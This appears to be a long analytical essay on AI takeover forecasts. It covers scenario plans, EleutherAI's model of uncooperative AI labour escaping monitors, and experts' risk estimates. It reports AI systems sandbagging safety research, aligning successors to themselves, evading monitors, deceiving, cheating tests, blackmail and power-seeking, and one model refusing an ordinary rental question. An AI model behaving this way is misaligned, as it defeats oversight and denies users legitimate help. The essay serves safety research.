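The plans also differ in how carefully people can hand safety research over to AI. Under Plan A, they have years to test the systems before relying on them. Under Plan C, they hand the research over quickly and accept that the handover will be rough. Under Plan D, the team tries to get useful research out of AI systems while preparing for a handover that is at least plausibly safe.

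Greenblatt estimated a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. For Plan D, he gave about 45%. These are conditional probabilities, so to get an overall risk we also need the chance of ending up in each situation. Take some invented weights and leave out B and C for simplicity. With a 10% chance of Plan A, 60% of D and 30% of E, the total is:

0.10 × 0.07 + 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.502, or about 50%.

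If ten percentage points moved from Plan D to Plan A, perhaps because the United States and China began serious talks, the total would fall to about 46%, even though nobody had learned anything new about how to align AI.

Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and kept D at about 45%. The table shows the effect of this change and the figures of an invented forecaster who thinks extra effort makes little difference.

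| | Risk under A | Risk under D | Risk under E | Total | Total after moving ten points from D to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's 2025 estimates | 7% | 45% | 75% | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| With his later estimate for A | 19% | 45% | 75% | 51.4% | 48.8% |
| Invented forecaster | 40% | 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

All three totals are close to 50%, but they have very different implications. With Greenblatt's original estimates, better politics would remove almost four percentage points of risk. The invented forecaster expects it to remove only one, because she thinks the technical problem is hard even with ten years of work. An overall probability of takeover combines a view of the technology with a prediction about human choices, and readers can't tell from the total how much comes from each.

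The mixture can also help people choose where to work. Moving ten points from Plan E to Plan D lowers the first total by three points, to 47.2%. Moving ten points from D to A lowers the total by more than that on Greenblatt's original figures, but by less on his later ones. Getting a few determined people inside a company may also be easier than arranging a treaty. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and stressed the importance of AI companies' staff and leaders.

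These estimates may differ from the effects of adopting a policy. Governments might agree to Plan A only after a frightening incident, and such incidents may be more common in worlds where alignment is hard. The risk across worlds that end up with Plan A would then be higher than the risk if governments adopted it in a typical world. It could instead be lower if governments that can agree on a treaty are better at carrying it out. The 3.8-point drop therefore measures how a forecaster should react to news that Plan A has become more likely, and the benefit of campaigning for it could be larger or smaller.

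### How much weight a story can bear

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, dismissed *AI 2027* as a "work of fiction", the Irish Examiner reports. *AI 2027* itself says that much of it is guesswork. Whether fiction this heavily researched tells us anything about the real future depends on which part of it we use.

Two endings can't represent many of the ways that AI development might go. *AI 2040* has a similar gap, according to a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project announcement. He finds it strange that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how much power they have under the plan's own premises. A takeover would change who is in charge of oversight and their reasons for slowing down. Adding branches helps, but each one needs its own chain of guesses, and readers won't know how likely it is unless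 somebody gives it a probability.

Scenario writers also choose which branches a story can take. Outside comments and tabletop exercises may expose weak steps, but players who begin from a scenario's premises are less likely to question them. *AI 2027* partly addresses this by inviting people to publish competing scenarios and offering prizes for the best. Writing one is more useful than exchanging overall probability estimates, because a sceptic has to explain, for example, how staff at the fictional company OpenBrain find out in time that its Agent-3 model is only trying to look good.

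The problem of scoring scenarios is harder to fix. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that for his 2021 scenario he guessed a plausible continuation for each year and wasn't confident in every detail. That is a sensible way to write a scenario, but it lets an author take credit for the details that come true and dismiss the rest as incidental. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade the first year of *AI 2027* fairly because it contained so many numbers, but the passages about oversight contain far fewer, which makes them harder to grade.

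Scenario writers could change that by predicting what share of leading models will still reason in readable text by a given date, or how many deliberately misaligned models a team of assessors will fail to spot. They could also name an observation that would make them abandon the scenario. Readers could check these predictions years before anyone knew which ending was right.

Scenarios can help find a plan's weak points even without good probabilities. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends preparing several measures that depend on different conditions. A plan that needs three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, succeeds 12.5% of the time, but if there are three plans that each need a different one of those conditions, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. Real conditions are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. Still, a company that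 relies on reading its models' reasoning can use *AI 2027* to consider what it would do if that reasoning became unreadable. A later section covers similar advice from RAND, a research organisation that has long used scenarios in defence planning.

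## Mathematical models of the race between oversight and capability

Scenarios describe events in sequence, but oversight also involves feedback loops. AI systems that cooperate with their overseers can help build better monitors, which help keep later systems cooperative. Systems that resist oversight can weaken the monitors, which lets more systems like them through. Verbal arguments rarely settle which loop will dominate. A mathematical model can track both at once if its builders are willing to estimate a number for every link.

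In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a model of this kind. Its main author, David Johnston, meant it as a proof of concept for part of an early-warning system for loss of control. In the central run, which uses the best estimate for every input, about 25% of the AI work that goes into building new AI ends up uncooperative. When the inputs vary, 35% of the simulated runs end well, but neither percentage is a probability of AI takeover.

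### Two pools of work

The model covers only the AI labour that builds the next AI, and splits this labour into two pools. Cooperative work supports oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Work is uncooperative if a good enough later audit would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in successor systems. An example is an agent secretly holding back on safety research and training its successor to do the same. The split is by task, so an AI that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

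People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, perhaps by rewarding the wrong thing in training. EleutherAI calls this leakage. The model includes no leakage in the other direction, on the assumption that carelessness rarely makes a system more cooperative. Developers counter leakage by documenting kinds of misbehaviour and then fixing them with new training data, filters or restrictions. A fix shrinks the pool of uncooperative AI and prevents some new leakage into it.

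Misbehaviour becomes harder to see because uncooperative AI works on evading the monitors. Capability growth also brings new kinds of failure that nobody has looked for yet, even if no system is trying to hide. An autonomous research organisation is much harder to check than an assistant that does a few well-defined jobs.

### A clock that counts growth

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, not in calendar dates. One unit of time passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.72 (the number e, which makes the algebra simpler). A doubling takes about 0.69 units.

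If AI labour doubles every five months in one world and every ten months in another, then in the model new systems, leaks, monitors and evasion methods all arrive twice as fast in the first world, because they all come from labour or its growth. The uncooperative share therefore passes through the same sequence of values in both worlds, but takes half as long in the first. This means EleutherAI doesn't have to predict how fast AI will progress, a prediction other forecasters have had to revise several times.

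The model's conclusion that speed doesn't matter holds only if nothing important runs on calendar time. If people need three months to investigate a failure however fast AI is growing, faster growth means less repair in each of the model's time steps, so speed does matter. The same is true of laws, hiring and court cases. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to worry about pace, which is that human institutions may not speed up along with AI.

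EleutherAI defines parity as the point where AI labour equals human labour, so that removing the AI would halve the rate of progress. Its model starts with AI labour at a fifth of human labour and reaches parity after 2.3 doublings, which takes about a year at its central growth estimate. Parity may already be closer, because the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated would put AI labour at 0.7 of human labour, about half a doubling short.

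### One step of the calculation

In slightly simplified notation, these are the quantities that determine how the uncooperative share changes:

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 0.05 |
| h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 |
| k | Leakage rate, the same for people and cooperative AI | 0.062 |
| r | Relative self-propagation: how well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work | 1 |
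| f | Fixed fraction: the share of misbehaviour that existing fixes stop | 0.28 |
| d | Share of the stopped work that is lost instead of becoming cooperative work | 0.7 |
| g | Speed at which new systems replace old ones, relative to growth | 1.75 |

The calculation has four lines:

G = k(1 − u + h) + ru

U = (1 − f)G

F = 1 − u + h + ru − dfG

change in u per tick = g(U/F − u)

G is the uncooperative work that would appear if none were stopped. It consists of leakage from people and cooperative AI, plus whatever the uncooperative pool reproduces. U is the part of G that gets past the fixes, and F is all new production. In the last line, the existing uncooperative share moves gradually towards the uncooperative share of new production.

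With the central values:

G = 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05 = 0.419

U = 0.72 × 0.419 = 0.302

F = 6 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 = 5.918

U/F = 0.051

change in u = 1.75 × (0.051 − 0.050) = about 0.0017 per tick

The uncooperative share starts at 5%, and 5.1% of new production is uncooperative, so the share is almost flat at first, rising by less than a fifth of a percentage point per tick. EleutherAI assumed this flat start. It had no direct measurement of leakage, so it chose the rate that would hold today's share roughly steady.

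The same lines show why speed drops out. If S is the overall speed of growth, the share changes by S × (U − uF) each month while the clock advances by S × F. Dividing the first by the second leaves U/F − u, without S. (The factor g then allows for old systems going out of use.)

The fraction of problems that developers have fixed also changes. It depends on three stocks: documented but unfixed problems, fixed problems, and hidden problems.

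observed fraction = (documented + fixed) / (documented + fixed + hidden)

fixed fraction = fixed / (documented + fixed + hidden)

If today's problems are divided into 100 equal units, the central values put 22 in the documented stock, 28 in the fixed stock and 50 in the hidden stock. The observed fraction, which includes both documented and fixed problems, is therefore 50%, and the fixed fraction is 28%. People and cooperative AI add to the documented stock, and repair moves problems from there to the fixed stock. Uncooperative AI and growth itself add to the hidden stock. Because the model measures every stock relative to total AI labour, monitoring has to grow as fast as AI just to keep these fractions constant.

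### Why the share climbs to a quarter

With no human labour (h = 0) and everything else unchanged, the uncooperative share starts to rise because 8% of new production is uncooperative, well above the existing 5%.

This happens because, without human labour, the uncooperative pool's own reproduction makes up a larger share of new production. It accounts for 0.05 of about 6 units at the start, but 0.05 of about 1 without people. Leakage isn't the cause, because people and cooperative AI leak at the same rate.

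Monitoring then weakens as well. In the central estimate, a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring. As the pool of uncooperative labour grows, the observed fraction falls to about 34% and the fixed fraction falls from 28% to 19%. The equations then balance at an uncooperative share of 25%, compared with about 16% if the fixed fraction had stayed at 28%.

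EleutherAI treats 10% as a danger threshold, though it calls the exact level somewhat arbitrary. The central run crosses 10% when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after parity, and doesn't pass 20% until more than five years after parity. Many of the sampled runs are faster, and a quarter of those that end above 20% pass that level within about five months of parity.

The model suits a world in which most work is cooperative. Beyond the danger line, uncooperative AI might attack cooperative systems instead of just hiding from monitors, or companies might move resources from growth into repair. The equations include neither possibility, so the 10% crossing is more informative than the 25% plateau.

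In this model, no single handover decides the outcome and nothing special happens at parity, partly because the model assumes constant rates, which produce smooth curves. It is still a useful alternative to scenarios in which the outcome depends on one meeting or one AI model.

### What would keep the share below the line

EleutherAI changed one input at a time to see what would bring the central run under 10%.

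| Single change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from cooperative AI | About half the estimate |
| Weaker self-propagation | About 30% below that of cooperative work |
| More monitoring | About 3 times as much |
| Faster repair | About 6 times as fast |

Improving human inputs alone, through a lower starting share or less leakage from people, helps only in the early years. The run then converges on the same path because human labour contributes less and less. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have seen.

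From this, EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety. That would triple the amount of monitoring only if returns don't diminish. In the same analysis, EleutherAI also considers it plausible that output grows with the square root of investment, in which case tripling monitoring would take nine times the investment.

In the companion essay *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston writes that a small change in the other direction, making self-propagation 3–4% more effective, turns the central run into a full takeover. With the central values, an uncooperative share of 40% slowly falls back, because only 39.2% of new production is uncooperative. If self-propagation is 4% stronger, 40.1% of new production is uncooperative, and the share keeps rising.

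Nobody can measure self-propagation to within 4%. Johnston describes the amount happening today as "almost none". The central value of 1 is a starting assumption, based on the idea that both pools consist of the same kind of labour and can copy each other's successful strategies.

The model also counts all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating, because EleutherAI expects this to become more accurate as AI does more of the work. If only a tenth of it is self-propagating, the uncooperative share ends near 1.5%, which is well below the danger line instead of well above it. The overselling that Greenblatt found, for example, would count as self-propagating only if it made later models more likely to oversell, perhaps by getting into their training data. Researchers could look for that kind of transmission directly. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language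 version of the work, says the single most important thing to understand is the shift towards misbehaviour that no longer needs human help.

### An alarm that often sounds in safe worlds

Developers would have to base an early warning on the misbehaviour they can see. EleutherAI tested a simple rule on its sampled runs: when AI labour equals human labour, check whether observed misbehaviour is above today's rate of about 2.5%. Of the runs at or below that rate, 60% end well, compared with 29% of the runs above it and 35% overall. These percentages imply roughly the following split for every 100 runs:

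| Observed misbehaviour at parity | Runs that end well | Runs that end badly |
|---|---|---|
| At or below today's rate | 12 | 8 |
| Above today's rate | 23 | 57 |

The alarm sounds in 57 of the 65 bad runs, but also in 23 of the 35 good ones. Because most runs trigger it, the chance of a good outcome falls only from 35% to 29% when it sounds. Silence is stronger evidence, raising that chance to 60%. If people wait until AI labour is five times human labour, the alarm sounds in 79% of bad runs and 22% of good ones, but the fastest bad runs have passed 20% by then.

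In the model, a real rise in misbehaviour usually appears in the observed rate, though it looks smaller than it is because misbehaving systems weaken the monitors that produce that rate. The rise is still visible because growth is already adding hidden problems, so a little more deliberate evasion makes only a small difference at first. Evasion methods also take time to develop.

A clean record still never proves safety. For every good run in the sample, there is a bad run whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. That is a wide margin when the rate itself is only 2.5%, so more precise monitoring might distinguish some of these pairs. A high observed rate can be conclusive. In the model, monitors never flag innocent behaviour, so an observed rate of 20% means that the true rate is at least 20%. A reader of Johnston's essay objected that more sensitive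 detectors may also raise more false alarms, so a rising count means little unless someone tracks those too.

EleutherAI proposes to estimate the true rate by running each new generation of audits on the same set of older models. Suppose the original audits put a model's rate at 2.5%, and later audits put it at 3.8%, 4.7%, 5.0% and 5.0%. Because the estimates level off, they would suggest that the true rate was about 5% and that the original audits caught half of it. Repeating this for several models would show whether the fraction caught by the original audits was rising or falling. Companies would have to keep their old models, their audit tools and a sample of the models' work.

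Anthropic's model cards offer some early support for the mathematical model, since older AI models tend to get worse misbehaviour scores under newer audits. EleutherAI counts this as a successful prediction, but almost any theory in which audits improve would have predicted it, and the AI judges changed along with the audits. A more distinctive prediction is that observed misbehaviour should start to bend upwards as human labour declines, and that researchers should find misbehaviour passing from one AI model to another. If neither happens, the mathematical model is probably wrong about what drives the rise in misbehaviour.

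AI systems that behave well almost all the time while waiting for a chance to do serious harm unseen would be much harder to catch. Johnston counts the waiting itself as uncooperative, but a monitor would have to recognise it. Johnston offers two plausible replies, without claiming that they rule the problem out. The first is that a small group of these defectors, able to sabotage perhaps one research project in fifty, would struggle to stop people discovering a new detection method. The second is that cooperative red-teamers have far more resources and would probably find the defectors' strategy first. Both replies assume that cooperative work already dominates, which would need separate evidence.

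### *AI 2027* as a jump in leakage

EleutherAI also described *AI 2027* in the terms of its model. The scenario's Agent-4 meets both parts of the definition of uncooperative because it holds back on some alignment research and plans to align its successor to itself. In both the scenario and the model, oversight weakens as AI labour grows, monitors still catch some of the misbehaviour, and people recover mainly by making AI easier to observe.

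EleutherAI holds leakage at about 6% in its own model but represents Agent-3's failed attempt to align Agent-4 in *AI 2027* as a jump to 90%. It thinks leakage changes too little in its model and too much in *AI 2027*.

A sudden jump in the uncooperative share of AI work should be visible. If monitors catch only 10% of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share rises from 5% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 0.5% to 5% before the new systems have had time to work out how to hide. EleutherAI contrasts this with a scenario in which leakage has been about 47% all along. Nearly 40% of AI work is already uncooperative in that scenario, but monitors catch only about 7% of it, so the observed rate is much like today's. The outcome is just as bad and comes without obvious warning, but the scenario requires worse monitoring than EleutherAI considers plausible.

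The warning depends on evasion taking time, but Google's accidental penalty made shortcuts harder to see without any system working to evade detection. If leakage jumped at the same time as a similar change in training, the observed rate could stay flat or even fall.

The comparison also gives a rough idea of what recovery would take. With leakage at 90%, holding the uncooperative share just above 10% in the model takes about thirty times as much monitoring and repair. EleutherAI estimates that in the scenario's slowdown ending, progress slows to a tenth of its former pace and safety effort rises about tenfold. The slower pace allows ten times as much monitoring per tick, and by the square-root rule the extra effort multiplies that by about three, for a total of roughly thirty times as much. This match deserves little weight, because the inputs are guesses from a story and a leakage rate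 of 80% or 99% would have given a very different answer. The model also can't represent the alignment breakthrough that averts disaster in *AI 2027*.

### Where the 35% comes from

To produce the 35%, EleutherAI chose a range for each of seven inputs, drew values from those ranges at random, discarded draws in which monitoring changed implausibly fast, and ran the model on the rest. It then counted the runs that ended with an uncooperative share below 10%, so the result depends as much on the chosen ranges as on how the world works.

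The result depends heavily on the range chosen for leakage. About 18% of the draws come from a tail of very high leakage, between 22% and 95%, which represents worlds where alignment is very hard. None of these runs can end well, because leakage that high keeps the share above 10% even if every other input takes the best value in its range. Of the remaining 82%, about 43% end well. Without any new evidence about AI, increasing the tail to 40% of the draws would lower the headline figure to about 26%, and removing the tail would raise it to 43%.

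Other ranges also skew the result. Self-propagation runs from 0.85 to 1.35, so 70% of the draws give uncooperative work an advantage, and none comes near the 0.7 that would make the central run succeed. The leakage range skews the result the other way, with more than a third of draws below the 3% that would make that run succeed. Running more simulations would estimate the 35% more precisely but would not make it a better forecast. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, another modelling exercise, acknowledges that stacking so many uncertain claims makes the end result "somewhat arbitrary".

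The evidence behind the central values is thin in places. The observed rate of 2.5% draws on OpenAI's monitoring of real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tasks. OpenAI found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of cases, depending on the model. In Google DeepMind's tasks, models committed sabotage 2–3% of the time, but the rate fell to fractions of a percent in more natural versions. Estimates of the observed fraction from tests of monitors range from 30% to 90%. The central value for the advantage of evasion over monitoring is 2, but EleutherAI has no strong reason to think it isn't 10.

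EleutherAI argues that deception shouldn't invalidate the model, because a deceptive system can distort what monitors see far more easily than it can change the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. That may be true, but the model's leakage rate is estimated from the observed rate of misbehaviour, so anything that distorts the observations also distorts the estimate.

Assuming constant rates probably makes the outlook too optimistic. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation fluctuate, the share of good runs fell to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the swings were. Even a temporary run of bad luck may be impossible to reverse, and good luck doesn't make the world permanently safer.

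The model's lack of any policy response has the opposite effect. Its companies and governments change nothing as misbehaviour rises, although real companies have changed their practices after incidents. More capacity for oversight doesn't guarantee more oversight, however, because a company may skip checks it is able to run in order to save money or time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates the two for this reason.

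Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions but is more hopeful about using a better version for steering. Developers would start from a state they had other reasons to think was safe, track a few quantities, and respond whenever these drifted towards a buffer zone. The system would only have to warn them while cooperative work still dominated. This is less demanding than forecasting the outcome, but it still requires better measurements of leakage and self-propagation than anyone has now.

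### Models with different assumptions

EleutherAI knew of no earlier quantitative treatment of this race, but researchers have since modelled similar ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a race in which oversight research gets a fixed share of AI labour. Each field has a growth exponent, which is the returns to extra labour minus the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. For capability research, they use illustrative values of 1.40 and 1.01, which give an exponent of 0.39.

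Suppose the values for oversight research were 1.2 and 1.0, giving an exponent of 0.2. Oversight would then keep falling further behind, whether it received 1% of the labour or 50%. With an exponent above 0.39, it would eventually pull ahead with either share. The share of labour determines the long-run ratio only if the two exponents are equal.

This exposes an assumption in EleutherAI's model, that monitoring and AI labour grow in step. That amounts to setting the exponents equal, which is why tripling monitoring brings a lasting gain in that model. If oversight research has lower returns, the gain would fade. Li and colleagues caution that a larger budget can still gain valuable time, and that their work does not show fixed safety spending to be useless. They also give an example in which oversight falls behind even though most labour moves out of capability research and the explosion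 in capability never happens.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat alignment as something that decays without upkeep. If T is the human effort that goes into steering and checking AI, M is the gap between what agents can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify, and η is how readily alignment drifts, then alignment settles at:

T / (T + ηM)

With η at 1 and a gap of 0.4, an effort of 0.5 holds alignment at 0.56, where 1 is perfect, while an effort of 0.1 holds it at only 0.20. Automation also makes this effort harder to supply, because people learn to check work by doing it and lose that practice when the work is automated. EleutherAI's model omits this effect because it keeps human labour constant.

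*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) similarly concludes that alignment needs upkeep. In its evolutionary model, once people stop penalising misaligned systems, selection favours whichever systems grow fastest, and alignment can disappear unless people keep rewarding it. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment tests as a form of selection, in which models that score well shape the next generation whether or not they are valuable in real use. EleutherAI's equations leave out this mechanism, so repair in them never selects for misbehaviour that is harder to see.

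The models differ most in how they treat AI that checks AI. EleutherAI assumes that cooperative AI is as good at monitoring as people are, relative to its other abilities. Catalini and colleagues assume that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, so they multiply the drift rate by a large penalty. If AI checkers halve the gap in the example above from 0.4 to 0.2, but the penalty is 5, then with an effort of 0.5 alignment falls from 0.56 to 0.33, even though more of the work appears to have passed a check.

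The penalty is also an assumption, but researchers could measure it by planting flaws in AI-written work and having three reviewers look for them: a copy of the model that wrote it, an unrelated model and a person. If the copy missed mostly the same flaws that the original model missed in its own work, and the other two reviewers didn't, Catalini and colleagues would have the better starting assumption.

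## Individual experts' probabilities and the reasons behind them

EleutherAI had to choose a range for every input before its model could produce a percentage. Experts who give a single probability make similar choices, mostly in their heads, and the public often hears only the result. The table lists some well-known estimates. An asterisk marks views reported by someone other than the expert.

| Person | Date | Event | Time span | Conditions | Figure |
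|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None, but the next 2–10 years decide it | None | About 50% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Undated | Takeover by misaligned AI | None | None | 35% |
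| Ryan Greenblatt | Undated | Any catastrophic failure, including takeover | None | None | 50% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| Scott Alexander | 2026 | The first AI that people can no longer stop wants to eliminate them | None | Current safety effort | 20% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | About 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 |
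| David Dalrymple* | January 2026 | AI causes human extinction | None | No further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |
| Yann LeCun* | Undated | AI catastrophe | None | None | Near zero |
| Geoffrey Hinton* | Undated | AI causes human extinction | None | None | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei* | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 25% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky* | Undated | AI takeover | None | None | Over 98% |
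| Jan Leike | January 2026 | – | – | – | No number; alignment "increasingly looks solvable" |
| Boaz Barak | 2026 | – | – | – | No number; alignment is improving |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso* | Early 2026 | – | – | – | No number; current strategies will be enough |

### Figures that measure different things

These people are often estimating different events, so ranking them from most to least worried can mislead. Irving and Hubinger give the chance that everyone dies. Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives the chance of AI takeover. In a lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defines takeover as AI systems being in charge, with a person who wanted to stop them having no more chance than against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he doesn't assume that everyone would. If Irving expects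 AI to kill everyone by taking over, his probability of takeover must be at least 50%.

Greenblatt gave both figures in one conversation with his colleague Buck Shlegeris (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*). The 50% includes the 35% and adds outcomes such as an authoritarian seizure of power. He left out takeovers by AI that turns out to behave reasonably. A journalist could quote either figure as his "probability of doom".

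Time spans cause similar confusion. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to just under 10% over a decade, so two people who both give 10% can differ tenfold about the coming year if one means a year and the other a decade. Hubinger's figure is also a minimum, and Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers current risks low. Amodei's 25%, which Axios reports alongside Hinton's estimate, is not tied to a defined event.

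The three people in the table who give no number are all fairly optimistic about current methods. An average of the published figures would leave them out and probably make researchers look more pessimistic than they are. LeCun's low figure instead reflects his long-standing argument that language models won't lead to human-level AI. That argument is about capability, and is little evidence of whether people could oversee such a system.

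### Irving's even odds

Irving writes that his rough figure of 50% reflects how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. He doesn't expect people to resolve them until it is too late to change course.

Irving explains his reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Developers are training models to plan, which means choosing intermediate goals and correcting errors. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown are useful steps towards many long-term goals, so a good planner may seek power whatever its final goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Models already cheat in small ways, and Irving sees no strong reason to expect such a model to behave well once it can do something far worse.

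Developers hope to prevent this through character training, AI-assisted oversight and close monitoring. Irving thinks that could work, but he is doubtful because he expects a phase shift at human level. He adds that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model. Human choices could still lower the risk. He thinks developers should already have slowed down, and that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to make that happen.

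Unresolved disputes don't by themselves imply a 50% risk. Suppose there are two independent disputes, with even odds on each. The risk of disaster is 25% if both must turn out badly, and 75% if either is enough. Irving's figure therefore includes a judgement about how the disputes combine, and someone who shares his uncertainty about each dispute could reasonably give a very different number.

### Christiano's short timetable

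Christiano's estimate depends more on how fast AI advances. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He thinks people would quite likely lose control at some point during such rapid progress, and that companies would not notice and respond in time because their risk assessments are too immature. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to METR's findings.

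He puts the one-year risk at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. If he means 15%, and takeover requires superintelligence, then he expects takeover in 15 of every 33 worlds where superintelligence arrives that year, or about 45%. His alarm about the next twelve months is therefore compatible with giving people roughly even odds of staying in control if superintelligence arrives. The 50% risk over three years would require a steady risk of about 21% a year.

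Christiano's estimate of nearly 50% is conditional, and reports describe the condition differently. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) describes it as AI companies failing to take "proactive steps", which might suggest that some extra safety work would be enough. Wells's report of the lecture gives the condition as development continuing as rapidly as possible, and adds that Christiano called the risk "exceptionally high" even if governments slow development.

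In 2026 he also gave a figure that bears more directly on oversight, guessing a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By a breakdown he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. His overall probability of takeover was similar at the time, but he called this partly a coincidence. Takeover could still happen if developers applied sound methods badly, and it might be avoided if researchers replaced methods that failed.

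With invented numbers, suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down. Takeover follows half the time if they do and 15% of the time if they don't:

0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.24, or about 24%.

Nearly half of that risk comes from scenarios in which the methods could have worked, so a forecast that scalable oversight is technically possible would lower the risk estimate much less than it seems to.

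Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that alignment failure made the future about 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This expected loss combines the chance of failure with its severity. Since he thought complete failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value, it corresponds to a probability of failure only a little above 10–20%. His estimate had no deadline, so we can't use it to measure how much his view of any particular year has changed.

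### Greenblatt's two changes of mind

Greenblatt has become more optimistic about the technology and less optimistic about the people in charge of it. In 2026 he wrote that, at any given level of capability, misalignment looked technically easier to handle than he had thought. Training had more predictable results than he expected, and AI had come some way towards automating its own development while still reasoning in readable text, which matters because he considers hidden reasoning one of the main routes to scheming. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* adds that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, although researchers have put less effort into them than he hoped.

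But he also came to think that AI companies were less competent, there was less time, and governments were less willing to act. He had expected companies not to release models that obviously cheated, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away. He now says this was wrong.

These two changes can cancel out in a single probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone once saw a 50% chance that the problem was hard and a 60% chance that companies would mishandle it if so, for a risk of 30%. Now they give 40% and 75%. The risk is still 30%, but the most useful thing to do may well have shifted from research towards influencing companies.

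Greenblatt also guesses that about a third of the risk comes from scheming by AI systems that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later systems. If we apply that split to his 35%, the earlier systems account for about 12 percentage points and the later ones for about 23. Preventing early scheming would therefore leave most of the risk, unless it also gave people a trustworthy AI workforce to deal with the rest.

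### The case for optimism

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says he was nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were deceiving people and cheating on tests. He wrote an internal memo about it at Anthropic, which he says "didn't age well". Over the following months, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits, where one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another grades the result. Simple additions to training data almost eliminated one group of problems, which included blackmail.

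He infers that developers can keep correcting misbehaviour as they scale up training, as long as each model is only a little more capable than the last. He doesn't extend this confidence to superhuman systems.

Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, sees a similar trend. He thinks more capable models have generally followed their instructions better, and that developers can use models to monitor one another because there hasn't been much scheming or collusion. Tests miss some misalignment, but he thinks there is a limit to how much they miss. He still thinks AI could do a lot of harm, because more capable models have to meet a higher standard. For example, if AI does ten times as many high-stakes tasks, its rate of serious errors has to fall tenfold to keep the number of those errors the same.

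Critics replied that developers train away the misbehaviour they can see, so models would seem to improve over time whether or not they did. Barak accepts that AI might develop long-term goals later and hide them, or might already have done so, but he thinks neither is the most likely case.

Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the largest change. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected, and that he is optimistic about using weaker trusted models to monitor stronger ones. His lowest estimate of the chance of extinction is still one in twenty.

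### Will good behaviour survive past human level?

The disagreement over generalisation predates ChatGPT. Irving recalls sketching it on a blackboard with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour and scaled up would generalise to good behaviour. Irving doubted this and still does.

Amodei's side has gained some support since then. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, before anyone trains them to behave well. Researchers have also found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it behave worse in many others. This suggests that models have a general notion of good and bad conduct, which training could also push in the right direction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger lowered his probability that a coherent misaligned model would emerge just from learning to predict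 text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

Irving replies that capable models still generalise strangely. Claude Fable refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract because it flagged the question as possibly something like a cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation may improve with capability, but doesn't think we should rely on it as much as companies do.

Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that models won't learn to try taking over the world because developers train them on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a model to benefit from a takeover. Irving calls this argument completely wrong because a model could spend a week writing a multi-year plan, then carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week.

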